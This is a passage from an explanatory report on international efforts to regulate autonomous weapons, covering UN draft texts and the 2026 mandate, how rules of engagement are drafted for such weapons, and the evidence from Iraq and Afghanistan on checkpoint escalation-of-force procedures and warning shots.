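This ambiguity makes consensus possible but enforcement difficult. If a government sets no limit on how long its munitions may search for targets, critics can say it has ignored an agreed minimum, and the government can answer that it never agreed to one. Even the word "must" is less certain than it appears, because Türkiye stated that in the report it reflects only obligations each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and said it would conduct reviews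 according to its own obligations.

### What the drafts lost

The text became narrower between December 2025 and the final week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Chair's drafts by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, storing or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
| Types of target | Military objects only | Restriction deleted |
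| Limit on the number of engagements | Named as a measure | Deleted, though several states asked for it back |
| Law that control must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| The weapon's capabilities and effects | States ensure that they "are understood" | States ensure that they can be understood |

The chair explained the first deletion when he presented his revised draft, according to the United Nations transcript. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the matter to possible later negotiations, and Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the text forbids armies to use such a weapon but does not address companies that make one or governments that export it. Armenia separately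 wanted the text to cover the risk of buyers passing autonomous weapons on to others.

Norway wanted to spell out the limit on the number of engagements because an officer who reads "scale of operation" may not think of counting strikes. But Norway accepted that this broader phrase covers the limit, so those who removed the explicit limit could say it was redundant.

The change in the applicable law follows the wording of the convention's preamble and a suggestion from the United States. Norway thought the change made little difference, because human rights law would still have to be considered wherever it applies in war. Pakistan thought the new wording left out obligations that arise before anyone considers an attack. The new wording also does not mention police use, where human rights law sets the stricter standard.

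The last row in the table concerns understanding, the one requirement that even the most permissive theories of control share. The chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text requires only that it be possible. A weapon could meet this standard even if the officer who launches it has never read the manual. Separate provisions on training reduce the problem if armies take them seriously.

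The ICRC said the text had serious weaknesses because it lacked a restriction on targets and a ban on targeting people, but still urged governments to adopt it as a basis for negotiations. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland had already described the revised draft as the minimum it could accept. The report does contain a shared description of the weapons and some agreement on what their users should consider, which the group had been unable to produce in its earlier years.

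### A mandate to develop something

The group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what to do next. Treaty supporters wanted the conference to open negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) had counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, which is enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

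The conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Governments gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that they settled on "develop".

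Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The new mandate is stronger than the old one because it requires the experts to produce an instrument rather than collect elements of one. But even if they spend two years writing a detailed text, the same governments might accept it only as a political declaration.

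### For and against a treaty

Supporters argue that states have discussed the subject long enough and that armies are already fielding the weapons. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining issues, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch asked states to negotiate a protocol within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that the weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any rules existed. It also accused some states of using consensus to block progress.

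Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that human control is important but each state should choose its form. Russia supported further work under the convention, as long as the expert group remained a forum for discussion. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on the *Guardian*, says that Russia obstructed stronger limits in November by dragging out the talks. It also says that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or could accept a protocol, even though it was fighting a war in which both sides use many drones.

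The United States also opposed binding rules, according to both press accounts, and its September proposals were consistent with that position. Israel's delegate said that the United States, like his own government, saw the measures as tools, not requirements. Israel considers existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. Türkiye said that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument.

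China's position is harder to classify. In September its delegate supported developing rules for new technologies and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the result should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. A ban that applied only to weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and gave priority to preserving the consensus.

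The claim that existing law is sufficient is strongest where the law is clear, as in its ban on aiming weapons at civilians. The claim is weaker on the points that delegates could not settle in September, such as whether a commander must be able to recall a weapon that will search for hours. The delegates were interpreting the same law but reached different answers. Russia's proposal to let each state choose its own form of control would make those differences permanent.

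Treaty supporters have done much better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though its resolutions on these weapons are not binding. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. The United States voted for both but opposed the next resolution in 2025. In October 2026, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee calling for states to negotiate an instrument.

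The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks under the convention disappointed them. They could include the ban on targeting people and the limits dropped from the Geneva drafts. Russia has called discussion in any other forum counterproductive and would almost certainly stay out, probably along with the United States and Israel. The treaty would bind its members and might put pressure on other states, but the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale could still decide for themselves what human control requires.

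## How rules of engagement are built

A government that wants its forces to control autonomous weapons in a certain way has to put that into orders. Rules of engagement already do this for other weapons. They combine what the law allows, what the government wants and what the mission requires. They also have to be simple enough for a tired soldier to remember.

Carswell argues that treaties and customary law do not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement. The law forbids soldiers to cause "excessive" civilian harm, for example, but that word sets no clear limit. A commander can instead set a definite limit that is stricter than the law and much easier to follow, such as a ban on any attack likely to kill a child, or to kill more than a stated number of people.

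Rules of engagement are usually secret, so outsiders know about their structure mostly from handbooks. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains an unclassified menu of rules with blanks that any country can fill in. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a similar guide for drafting national and multinational rules.

### The parts of a set of rules

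| Question | Example adapted from the Sanremo menu |
|---|---|
| Whom or what may troops attack? | Declared hostile forces and other military objectives |
| How must they identify a target? | By sight, or by a stated number of other means, such as thermal imaging or intercepted signals |
| With which weapons? | No shelling of populated areas unless someone can see where the shells land |
| Where? | No closer than a stated distance to a border |
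| Who can permit more? | A named commander, who holds back a rule until it is needed |

The identification rule matters most for autonomous weapons. The strictest version requires troops to identify a target by sight, though they may use binoculars. A Harpy, which recognises radars by their signals, could not meet this version but could meet one that accepts intercepted signals alone. A commander can therefore allow or rule out this kind of weapon by changing one line of the rules.

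Countries also differ on whether commanders may do things that the rules leave out. Under the Sanremo system, commanders must assume that they have no authority for such actions, except in self-defence. Under the American standing rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or someone has restricted it. Commanders may tighten these rules but must notify the defence secretary. If neither set of rules covered a newly issued autonomous weapon, a commander under the Sanremo system would have to ask before attacking with it, but an American commander would not.

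### From a request to a soldier's card

Cole and colleagues use a fictional naval operation to show how a rule reaches the people who apply it. A multinational force is enforcing a United Nations embargo. Warships from a country called Bravo are harassing the force, and Bravo is letting smugglers use its coastal waters. The commander asks for two new rules. One would allow deadly force against anyone using force to interfere with the mission, and the other would allow entry into Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. A request has to explain why the commander needs each rule and what will happen without it.

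The superior headquarters approves the first rule but refuses the second because the UN secretary-general is about to try diplomacy. The commander then issues the approved rule to the force. Senior officers keep control of some powers that the force already has. Only the operation's commander can release the rule on firing to disable a ship, and only the multinational commander can release the rule on boarding a suspect ship without consent.

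Each message repeats the full text of every rule in force. This is a sensible precaution, because the handbook's sample approval misnumbers the new rule in one place. Anyone relying on that number alone would look up a broader rule, which allows deadly force to accomplish the mission.

The last step is to put the rules on a pocket card. The handbook's model card for peace operations has a blank for the task, so this rule might become "You may use necessary and proportional force, up to and including deadly force, to stop anyone using force against the embargo." Under the card's other rules, its holder must fire only aimed shots, use no more force than necessary and take care not to injure anyone else. The card omits the refused request and the diplomacy behind it.

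The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an American manual, recommends writing the rules in short sentences with one idea in each. When the rules change, units can print the new rules card in a different colour and destroy the old ones. But nobody can consult a card in the middle of a crisis, so soldiers have to learn the rules by practising them. In one suggested exercise, an actor tries to steal ration packs. The soldiers may use some force to stop him, but they may use deadly force only to defend themselves if he threatens to kill them.

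### Status, conduct and hostile intent

When a rule is triggered by status, such as one that lets troops attack a declared hostile force, the main difficulty is identifying who has that status, while rules triggered by conduct, such as self-defence, require troops to interpret behaviour.

Status rules and conduct rules can overlap. The Sanremo rule on hostile forces covers enemy combatants and can also cover civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Against an enemy without uniforms, a status rule therefore works largely as a conduct rule. An autonomous weapon's target profile works more like a pure status rule, because the weapon attacks whatever has the listed features.

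Hostile intent is the hardest term to apply. Cole and colleagues divide it into capability and intention. Troops can often see capability, for example when an aircraft comes within range to release its weapons. They have to infer intention, and the handbook lists possible signs of it:

- aiming a weapon
- taking up an attack profile
- tracking someone with radar or a laser
- passing on targeting information
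- laying mines
- failing to respond to a warning

Cole and colleagues stress that no checklist can settle whether someone has hostile intent. For example, they list pointing a radar at someone as a possible sign of hostile intent, but they also suggest aiming fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons, at an approaching ship to find out what its crew intends. Two captains who both followed this advice could each give the other a reason to fire. Ignoring a warning is just as ambiguous, because the person being warned may be deaf.

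American trainers may simplify the term "hostile intent". The *Operational Law Handbook* suggests teaching soldiers that an immediate threat of death or serious injury is the kind of hostile intent that justifies deadly force. This description is narrower than the formal definition but much easier to recognise.

### Imminence in a coalition

Suppose troops from several countries may fire only in self-defence. At night, a patrol sees two men burying what looks like a bomb beside a road that a convoy will use in the morning. American soldiers could treat the attack as imminent under their broad definition of imminence and shoot the men. Soldiers from a country with a narrower definition might have to wait, arrest the men or stop the convoy.

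Countries that agree on when an attack is imminent can still disagree about the rules for self-defence. Under the Sanremo approach, troops may use force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough, which is stricter than the American rules. Some countries treat defending a unit as a duty, while others treat it only as a right. In some countries, the right of self-defence may not extend to protecting another country's citizens.

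Coalition commanders use a table of what each country's forces may do. In a sample table for four navies, Nation B may fire warning shots but may not fire to disable a ship. Nation C may do neither, and only Nation D may board. If a smuggler ignores a warning shot, Nation B's captain has to call for another navy's ship, and a smuggler who knew the table could use these limits to decide which ships to ignore.

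Cole and colleagues want countries to negotiate these differences away where they can, without simply adopting the most restrictive position, and to tell each other about any that remain. If the rules conflict over self-defence, American forces keep following their own until the conflict is resolved. Sharing an autonomous weapon would make it harder for a coalition to leave such differences unresolved, because someone would have to choose the weapon's settings before launch.

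### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders already have a simple way to regulate how readily their crews fire. They use three standard orders:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at things they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

An unidentified aircraft is a possible target under "free" but not under "tight". A commander can change the order as conditions change, for example when friendly aircraft are due to return.

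The same orders could govern a battery's automatic mode. Under "hold", the crew would keep it switched off. Under "tight", they could let it fire only at objects that move like ballistic missiles. Under "free", it could fire at any object that wasn't sending a friendly signal, which would be acceptable only if commanders had cleared the sky of other aircraft.

The three orders tell a crew what to do when they are unsure, but the Tornado shot down in 2003 shows that they offer little protection when the crew are confident and wrong. The aircraft's transponder had failed, so "free" would have left it exposed. "Tight" should have protected it, but the Patriot software had classified it as a missile, and a crew who trusted that classification would have thought they had identified a hostile target. Even "hold" might not have saved it, because the inquiry found that the crew believed they were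 defending themselves.

### A rule for an autonomous weapon

*Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Stanford's security centre, CISAC, proposes using these rules to regulate military AI because international law has no specific guidance on it. The idea is practical because commanders already know how to write, change and enforce such rules. But the rules would be a weak substitute for a treaty, because other countries usually cannot read them.

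A drafter would first have to decide which tasks to hand over. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), which draws on Ukrainian military doctrine, lists four tasks that an autonomous system can perform by itself: detection, identification, selection and engagement. A rule could allow the first three and leave engagement to a person. The invented rule below covers a data-linked version of the munition over the farming valley and allows all four.

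> Operators may use the munition to attack lorry-mounted air-defence radars belonging to the enemy's armed forces. The munition may search only the marked part of the valley, for no more than 20 minutes, and may make no more than two attacks. It may attack only an object that matches both a listed military radar signal and the thermal image of a listed vehicle. The commander must first judge that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The munition must not attack a crew who are surrendering. The operator must stop the attack if a change in circumstances undermines the commander's judgement. If the link fails, the munition must stop by itself. Only the brigade commander may extend these limits.

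| Term | Can a sensor or computer test it? | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Area, time and number of attacks | Yes, unless jamming upsets its navigation | Choosing the limits |
| Radar signal and thermal image | Yes, with some errors | Deciding which errors are tolerable |
| "Belonging to the enemy's armed forces" | Only by inference from the other features | Checking who else uses such equipment |
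| "Excessive" | No | The whole judgement |
| "Surrendering" | Not reliably | Watching the crew and stopping the attack |
| "A change in circumstances" | Only changes that someone has listed | Noticing the rest and deciding whether they matter |

The two matches required in point 2 help only if the sensors make different mistakes. If the weather service had bought its lorry from the army and fitted it with a similar radar, both tests could fail together.

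An American military lawyer would probably delete points 4 and 5, because the *Operational Law Handbook* advises against restating the law of war in rules of engagement. That advice makes sense for soldiers, who have already learned the law. An autonomous weapon has no such training, so whoever writes its rules must cover everything a soldier's rules leave out, either with a setting or by assigning it to a named person. No setting covers surrender, so point 5 works only if the operator can see the crew in time.

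Cole and colleagues' checklist for ordinary attacks also mixes factual checks with judgments. A computer could check whether a target is on a no-strike list, but not whether destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. Under the final step, the attacker may proceed but must keep watching and reassess if circumstances change.

### Looser American rules

At a briefing on the Iran war on 2 March 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "no stupid rules of engagement", according to Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026). The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating* reports that he also said American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities". This probably meant that fewer attacks needed approval from above, but in the quoted remarks he did not name a rule he had changed. Outsiders cannot compare the old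 rules with the new because much of the standing rules is classified, as rules for particular operations usually are.

Changes to the staff who help prevent civilian deaths are easier to trace. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued department-wide instructions on reducing civilian harm (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). Within months of Hegseth's arrival in early 2025, it had cut the staff working to prevent and investigate such harm by about 90 per cent, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. The Pentagon's inspector general found in spring 2026 that the cuts may have broken the law. Officials later considered restoring up to half of the posts, but a Pentagon official said there was no final decision.

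Hegseth argues for looser rules on the grounds that restrictions waste time and soldiers' lives. This argument has some merit, because when the rules forbid a lawful attack, the troops who must hold fire bear the risk. Hegseth has also said that Iran places military equipment beside hospitals and schools. If so, very strict rules could reward Iran for doing that.

Critics can answer that rules stricter than the law give commanders some room for error. An order to check every building against a recent image before striking it would slow a campaign down, but it might have saved the school in Minab. The public evidence on that strike points more directly to outdated intelligence and missing staff, and does not show that looser rules caused it. The strike is therefore a better argument against the cuts than against Hegseth's rules.

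Looser American rules could also make it harder to fight alongside allies whose rules have not changed. In September 2026 a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States had helped found the effort but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

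## From warning to lethal fire: the graduated sequence

Soldiers who cannot tell what a stranger intends need an option between shooting and waiting. Many rules of engagement give them a graduated sequence of steps, from a verbal warning to lethal fire, which armies call escalation of force. Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) reports that in early 2006 American troops in Iraq used some or all of these steps about ten times a day against drivers they thought might be a threat.

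The sequence gives an innocent person time to understand and obey. It also gives the soldiers evidence about anyone who does not obey, because a driver who has seen a rifle pointed at him and keeps driving toward them is more likely to mean harm than one who did not hear a shout.

### What each step tells people

| Step | Message to a driver | What it suggests if he keeps coming | An innocent reason |
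|---|---|---|---|
| Shout or signal by hand | Stop | Very little | He cannot hear, or does not know the language |
| Show the weapon | The order comes from armed people | He is not afraid of them | It is dark, or he is looking elsewhere |
| Block the road, or use a light or other non-lethal means | You cannot drive on without forcing your way | He is willing to force his way | He is going too fast to stop |
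| Fire a warning shot | The next shot may hit you | He accepts the risk of dying | He thinks someone is attacking him and speeds up |
| Fire to disable the car | You are not going any further | He will go on for as long as the car moves | The shot missed the engine, or he is hurt |

Lethal fire comes last and tells the driver nothing he can use.

The innocent reasons for missing one warning tend to persist to the next, so ignoring a later warning may be weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seems, even though each warning is harder to miss than the one before. A driver who misses a shout because he is arguing with his passenger may miss the raised rifle for the same reason. Soldiers who have watched him ignore three signals may think they have three pieces of evidence when they have one.

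Some steps also work badly in practice. Peter Chiarelli, then the second most senior American general in Iraq, told Stars and Stripes that the shouted warnings always bothered him because "most kids can't speak Arabic". Shots aimed at the engine can miss and hit the driver, who sits just behind it.

### When soldiers may skip steps

The sequence is for cases of doubt. If a driver opens fire, there is no longer any doubt, and the soldiers may shoot back at once. They may also skip any step that would be useless or that they have no time for. According to DSIAC's *USMC*, a page from a Pentagon research service, the US Marine Corps definition of the non-lethal steps presumes that the person using them has a right to self-defence.

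Soldiers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that completing the sequence gives them permission to kill. A driver who has ignored four warnings may be deaf, so soldiers need a separate reason to shoot him. Under the American rules that reason is hostile intent, and under the law-enforcement standard it is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The ignored warnings are evidence of such a reason but don't establish it on their own.

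Because the sequence ranks below the right of self-defence, a soldier can violate it without violating the rules of engagement. In one American army file, a patrol found an Iraqi man dead in his car with a bullet wound to the head. The investigating officer concluded in a typed statement that the conduct was within the rules of engagement. But a handwritten note on the same page reads "Proper escalation of force not used", according to *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, the American Civil Liberties Union's summary of files it obtained. The officer recommended more training, and nobody took statements from Iraqi witnesses.

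The procedure seems to have been weakly enforced. In mid-2005 the coalition's spokesman, Brigadier General Don Alston, said he knew of no soldier disciplined for shooting a civilian at a checkpoint or in traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*. Commanders who wanted fewer shootings also had to reassure their troops. When Chiarelli was asked by e-mail why he was trying to change the rules of engagement, he replied that he only wanted to prepare soldiers better.

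### Less than two seconds

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at 80 km/h, which is about 22 metres a second. The soldiers start to warn the driver when he crosses a line 120 metres out. Once he has understood the warning, he takes 2 seconds to react, and the car covers 44 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 35 metres. Reacting and braking therefore take up about 80 of the 120 metres, and the car covers the other 40 in 1.8 seconds. Every warning has to fit into those 1.8 seconds.

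Time for warnings = distance ÷ speed − reaction time − speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

| Speed of the car | Line at 120 m | Line at 200 m | Line at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 1.8 s | 5.4 s | 9.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 5.6 s | 11.4 s | 18.6 s |
| 30 km/h | 11.8 s | 21.4 s | 33.4 s |

To give four warnings and allow 3 seconds for each, the soldiers need 12 seconds. At 80 km/h the line would have to be almost 350 metres out, while at 30 km/h the original line is very nearly far enough out.

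Slowing the cars is therefore usually better than moving the line. A shout does not carry 300 metres, and nobody can see a hand signal at that distance at night. Speed bumps or staggered concrete blocks slow even a driver who has noticed nothing. They also make his behaviour easier to interpret, because an inattentive driver rarely smashes through a barrier. Colonel Brian Jones, who commanded an American brigade, asked his troops in 2006 for kits of sawhorses, cones, signs and spike mats to block the road well ahead of their vehicles.

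The calculation so far assumes that the soldiers will let the car come right up to them, which they won't do if they fear a bomb. Suppose they intend to shoot the driver once he is 50 metres away. That leaves him 70 metres in which to stop, and he needs 80. Even if he understands the first signal the instant he crosses the line, he will still be doing about 42 km/h when they open fire. No choice of warnings can help him, because the layout gives him too little room to stop.

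Real drivers may need more room than this. American road designers assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared. On those figures, a car at 80 km/h takes about 128 metres to stop, so it would not stop before the checkpoint even without a bomb line.

A soldier named Romero, speaking from a military prison, described a decision of this kind to NPR (2006). A car with one man in it was about 100 metres from his position and approaching at 30 to 40 miles an hour. NPR worked out that Romero had about six seconds before the car reached him. The driver would need part of that time to react and brake, which left between 2 and 4.5 seconds for warnings. Romero and his partner stepped into the road and fired warning shots.

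Romero noted that a man alone in a white car fitted the profile of a suicide bomber. Chiarelli wanted soldiers to count the people in each car for the same reason, since few if any car bombers in Iraq had carried a passenger. Counting helps soldiers rule out a car full of children, which is almost certainly not a bomb, but it does little to identify bombers, because a man driving alone is most likely going to work.

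### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the evening of 4 March 2005, American soldiers at a roadblock in Baghdad fired on a car heading for the airport. They killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, and wounded two others, including Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers Calipari had just arranged. The US Army's inquiry called the shooting a "tragic accident" and recommended no disciplinary action, according to JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent [US DOD]* (2005). Italy refused to sign the American report and published its own.

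The two governments disagreed about the car's speed. The New York Sun's *Italy Blames U.S. In Death of Agent* reports that the soldiers put it at around 50 miles an hour and the Italian investigators at half that. The Italians thought emotion had distorted the soldiers' estimates, which ran from 50 to 80. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, the man who fired said he had been thinking of his young daughters while he frantically counted the seconds.

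A press account from before the American report came out, which CounterPunch's *The Killing of Nicola Calipari* (2005) quotes, gives the distances. The soldiers flashed lights when the car was about 130 yards away, fired warning shots within 90 yards and used deadly force at 65. Applying the same reaction time and braking as before gives these results:

| | At 50 mph | At 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the lights to deadly force | 2.7 s | 5.3 s |
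| Distance the driver needed to stop | 80 m | 31 m |
| Distance he had after the lights | 59 m | 59 m |
| Distance he had after the warning shots | 23 m | 23 m |

The higher speed that the soldiers reported, which the American side relied on, would have given them more reason to be afraid, but it would also have meant that their warnings gave the driver no chance to stop in time. Even if he had responded to the lights immediately, he would still have been going about 38 miles an hour at 65 yards. At the lower speed that the Italians reported, he would have had time to stop after the lights, with about two and a half seconds to spare, provided he saw them and knew what they meant.

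Whether the car was going 25 or 50 miles an hour, the warning shots came too late for a driver who takes 2 seconds to react. He would barely have touched the brake before the soldiers fired at him. An unusually alert driver, reacting in 1 second, could just have stopped from 25 miles an hour but not from 50. One soldier, a New York policeman trained in judging speed, said that the car kept going at about 50 after the warning shots. At these distances almost any driver would have done the same, so the car's speed is poor evidence that the driver was ignoring the shots.

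The soldiers had turned back between 15 and 30 vehicles before the Italians arrived, and none had gone more than a few metres past the line where the lights began. But according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings*, the Italian car was the fastest the soldiers saw that evening, so the lights had worked only on slower cars. Its driver was also talking on the phone on a wet road while his passengers celebrated behind him.

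Both reports criticised the arrangements, but only one blamed the army for them. According to Human Rights Watch (2005), the American report found that the company had put out no warning signs or rubber speed bumps, which troops can easily carry and set up. It recommended teaching Iraqis how to behave at checkpoints, making soldiers consider what a driver can see, and finding a "more driver friendly alert signal". It also found that Italian officials had not told American troops that the car was coming. The Italian report concluded that the car's speed did not seem relevant "insofar as there were no warning signals", according to the ANSA news agency, cited in The Washington Times (2005).

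That conclusion goes too far, since whether any signal could have worked depends on the car's speed. But the Italians were right that a driver who does not know about a checkpoint has no reason to slow down for it. Signs and speed bumps would have done more to protect Calipari than a better decision in the last three seconds.

### Fewer deaths in Iraq

Far fewer Iraqi civilians died in escalation-of-force incidents after commanders ordered better checkpoint procedures, according to figures from an American military briefing that Macdonald (2006) reported for Reuters. American troops killed about 350 civilians in such incidents in 2005, or seven a week. The average fell to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June.

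Stars and Stripes reports more than 600 incidents, 30 deaths and 60 injuries over eight weeks in early 2006. That is also about four deaths a week, but these figures come from the military command in Baghdad too, so they are not an independent check on the briefing. Democracy Now!'s *350 Iraqi Civilians Killed at US Checkpoints in '05* (2006) reported that a senior intelligence official told Reuters there were 4,000 incidents in 2005.

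| Period | Incidents a week | Deaths a week | Deaths per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 77 | 7 | 9 |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | About 75 | 4 | 5 |
| June 2006 | About 50 | 1 | 2 |

If these counts are comparable, incidents fell by about a third and deaths by about 85 per cent. Deaths therefore fell mainly because a larger share of incidents ended without a death, not because there were fewer confrontations. Better signals, more obstacles and more patient soldiers could each explain this.

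The starting figure is doubtful, though. In March 2006 officials in Baghdad said that nobody could count the casualties of earlier years, because the military had not tracked them. Three months later the military gave a total for 2005. If that total missed some deaths, the real fall was larger. The number of incidents is even less certain, since the 2006 counts include cases in which nobody fired. Including those cases would lower the number of deaths per incident even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

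Reports from the time support the general scale of the briefing's figure. *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011) analysed the Iraq War Logs, a large set of leaked American military reports, and found nearly 300 civilian deaths in 2005, compared with the briefing's 350. It found only 22 in 2004, but some of the apparent rise may be due to soldiers recording more of the shootings.

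The new procedures may not explain all of the improvement. Drivers had another year to learn how to behave around American troops, and the figures do not show whether the troops were still manning as many checkpoints. More than 70 per cent of the incidents in early 2006 happened in daylight, so better lighting can't have been the main remedy. The figures also leave out attacks on the soldiers, so nobody can tell whether the troops took on more risk to spare lives.

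### "An amazing number of people"

In early 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, told troops by video, "We have shot an amazing number of people," and said that to his knowledge none had ever proved to be a threat. Oppel (2010) reported the remark in the *New York Times* and wrote that, by the military's count, troops at checkpoints and in convoys had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer.

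Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* gives a longer, more precise version of the claim. In more than nine months, McChrystal knew of no case in which his troops had hurt someone in an escalation-of-force incident and the vehicle turned out to contain a bomb or weapons. Many of the vehicles had families in them. He added that he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to decide very quickly in unclear situations.

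The remark covers only shootings that hurt someone, over about nine months. It leaves out bombers who turned away when they saw the soldiers, and attacks that succeeded because nobody fired. The numbers are also too small to show that no such driver is ever dangerous. If those 110 people were hit in 60 separate shootings and none involved an attacker, the true share of attackers could still be as high as about 5 per cent. There were car bombs in Iraq, and in the week before Chiarelli spoke to Stars and Stripes, a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle that turned out to be full of explosives.

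The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 120 insurgents killed in such incidents in the Iraq War Logs. Its total of 832 dead includes Iraqi soldiers and police. Insurgents were therefore roughly one in seven of the dead, or one in eight if the total excludes them. This is a higher share than McChrystal found, but it relies on the soldiers' own reports of whom they had shot.

We should expect a low share even if the soldiers do everything correctly. Suppose that one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, that every bomber ignores the warnings, and that one innocent driver in 100 also fails to respond. Out of 10,000 cars, 101 will reach the last step of the sequence, and 100 of those drivers will be innocent. If clearer signs reduce the innocent failures to one in 1,000, only 11 cars will reach that step. The bomber's car will still be among them, and 90 innocent drivers will have been spared.

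McChrystal had already issued new rules to reduce civilian deaths, but according to Oppel these shootings had not become less frequent. Written orders alone may therefore not explain the improvement in Iraq, where the American effort also included training videos, road-blocking equipment and a long-delayed campaign to tell the public what to do.

### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot needs no shared language and carries much further than a shout. It may also be the last way for soldiers to stop a driver they would otherwise kill. But the bullet can still hit someone. Iraq Body Count's *Man shot dead by US forces north of Taji* reports that a ricochet from an American warning shot killed Jasim Muhammad al-Mushadani, 36, as he approached a checkpoint north of Taji on 4 May 2006. Captain Jonathan Shiroma, a military police spokesman, complained that year that soldiers were using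 warning shots "way too often", usually against people who were just driving badly.

The practice is oldest and least controversial at sea. A ship moving at 15 knots takes more than four minutes to cover 2 kilometres, so its crew have time to answer by radio or change course. A shot across the bows lands in open water where the crew can see it, and sailors know what it means. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the normal sequence in 1999, when it ruled on a case in which Guinean patrol boats had fired on the tanker *Saiga*. A government ship should first signal by sound or light, and may then take other measures, including shots across the bows. It may use force against the vessel only as a last resort, after a further warning and with every effort not to endanger life. American law likewise requires the Coast Guard to fire a warning signal before firing into a ship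 that refuses to stop, unless the signal would endanger people or property nearby.

Police forces disagree about warning shots. German federal law counts a warning shot as notice that officers are about to use their guns. Dutch officers may fire one in place of a spoken warning if necessary. The US Justice Department forbids its officers, including FBI agents, to fire warning shots outside prisons. It does not set the rules for local police, and in 2017 eleven American police organisations agreed on a model policy that allows warning shots under three conditions. The officer must already be justified in using deadly force, the shot must have a defined target and pose no substantial risk of hurting anyone, and the officer must reasonably believe that it will make a deadly shot less likely.

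The first of those conditions is the most important. It prevents officers from firing to frighten people who are only disobedient, as Shiroma complained soldiers did in Iraq. It also means warning shots are rarely useful, since an officer facing an imminent threat to life seldom has time to fire one. The Justice Department's ban gives up those few useful shots to avoid stray bullets from all the others, which is reasonable in a city.

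Principle 10 of the 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials is the nearest thing to an international standard for police. It says officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning that they intend to use firearms, "with sufficient time for the warning to be observed". They may leave out the warning if it would put them at undue risk, would create a risk of death or serious harm to others, or would be clearly inappropriate or pointless. Principle 10 neither requires nor forbids a warning shot. The Basic Principles are not binding. They also apply to soldiers who exercise police powers.

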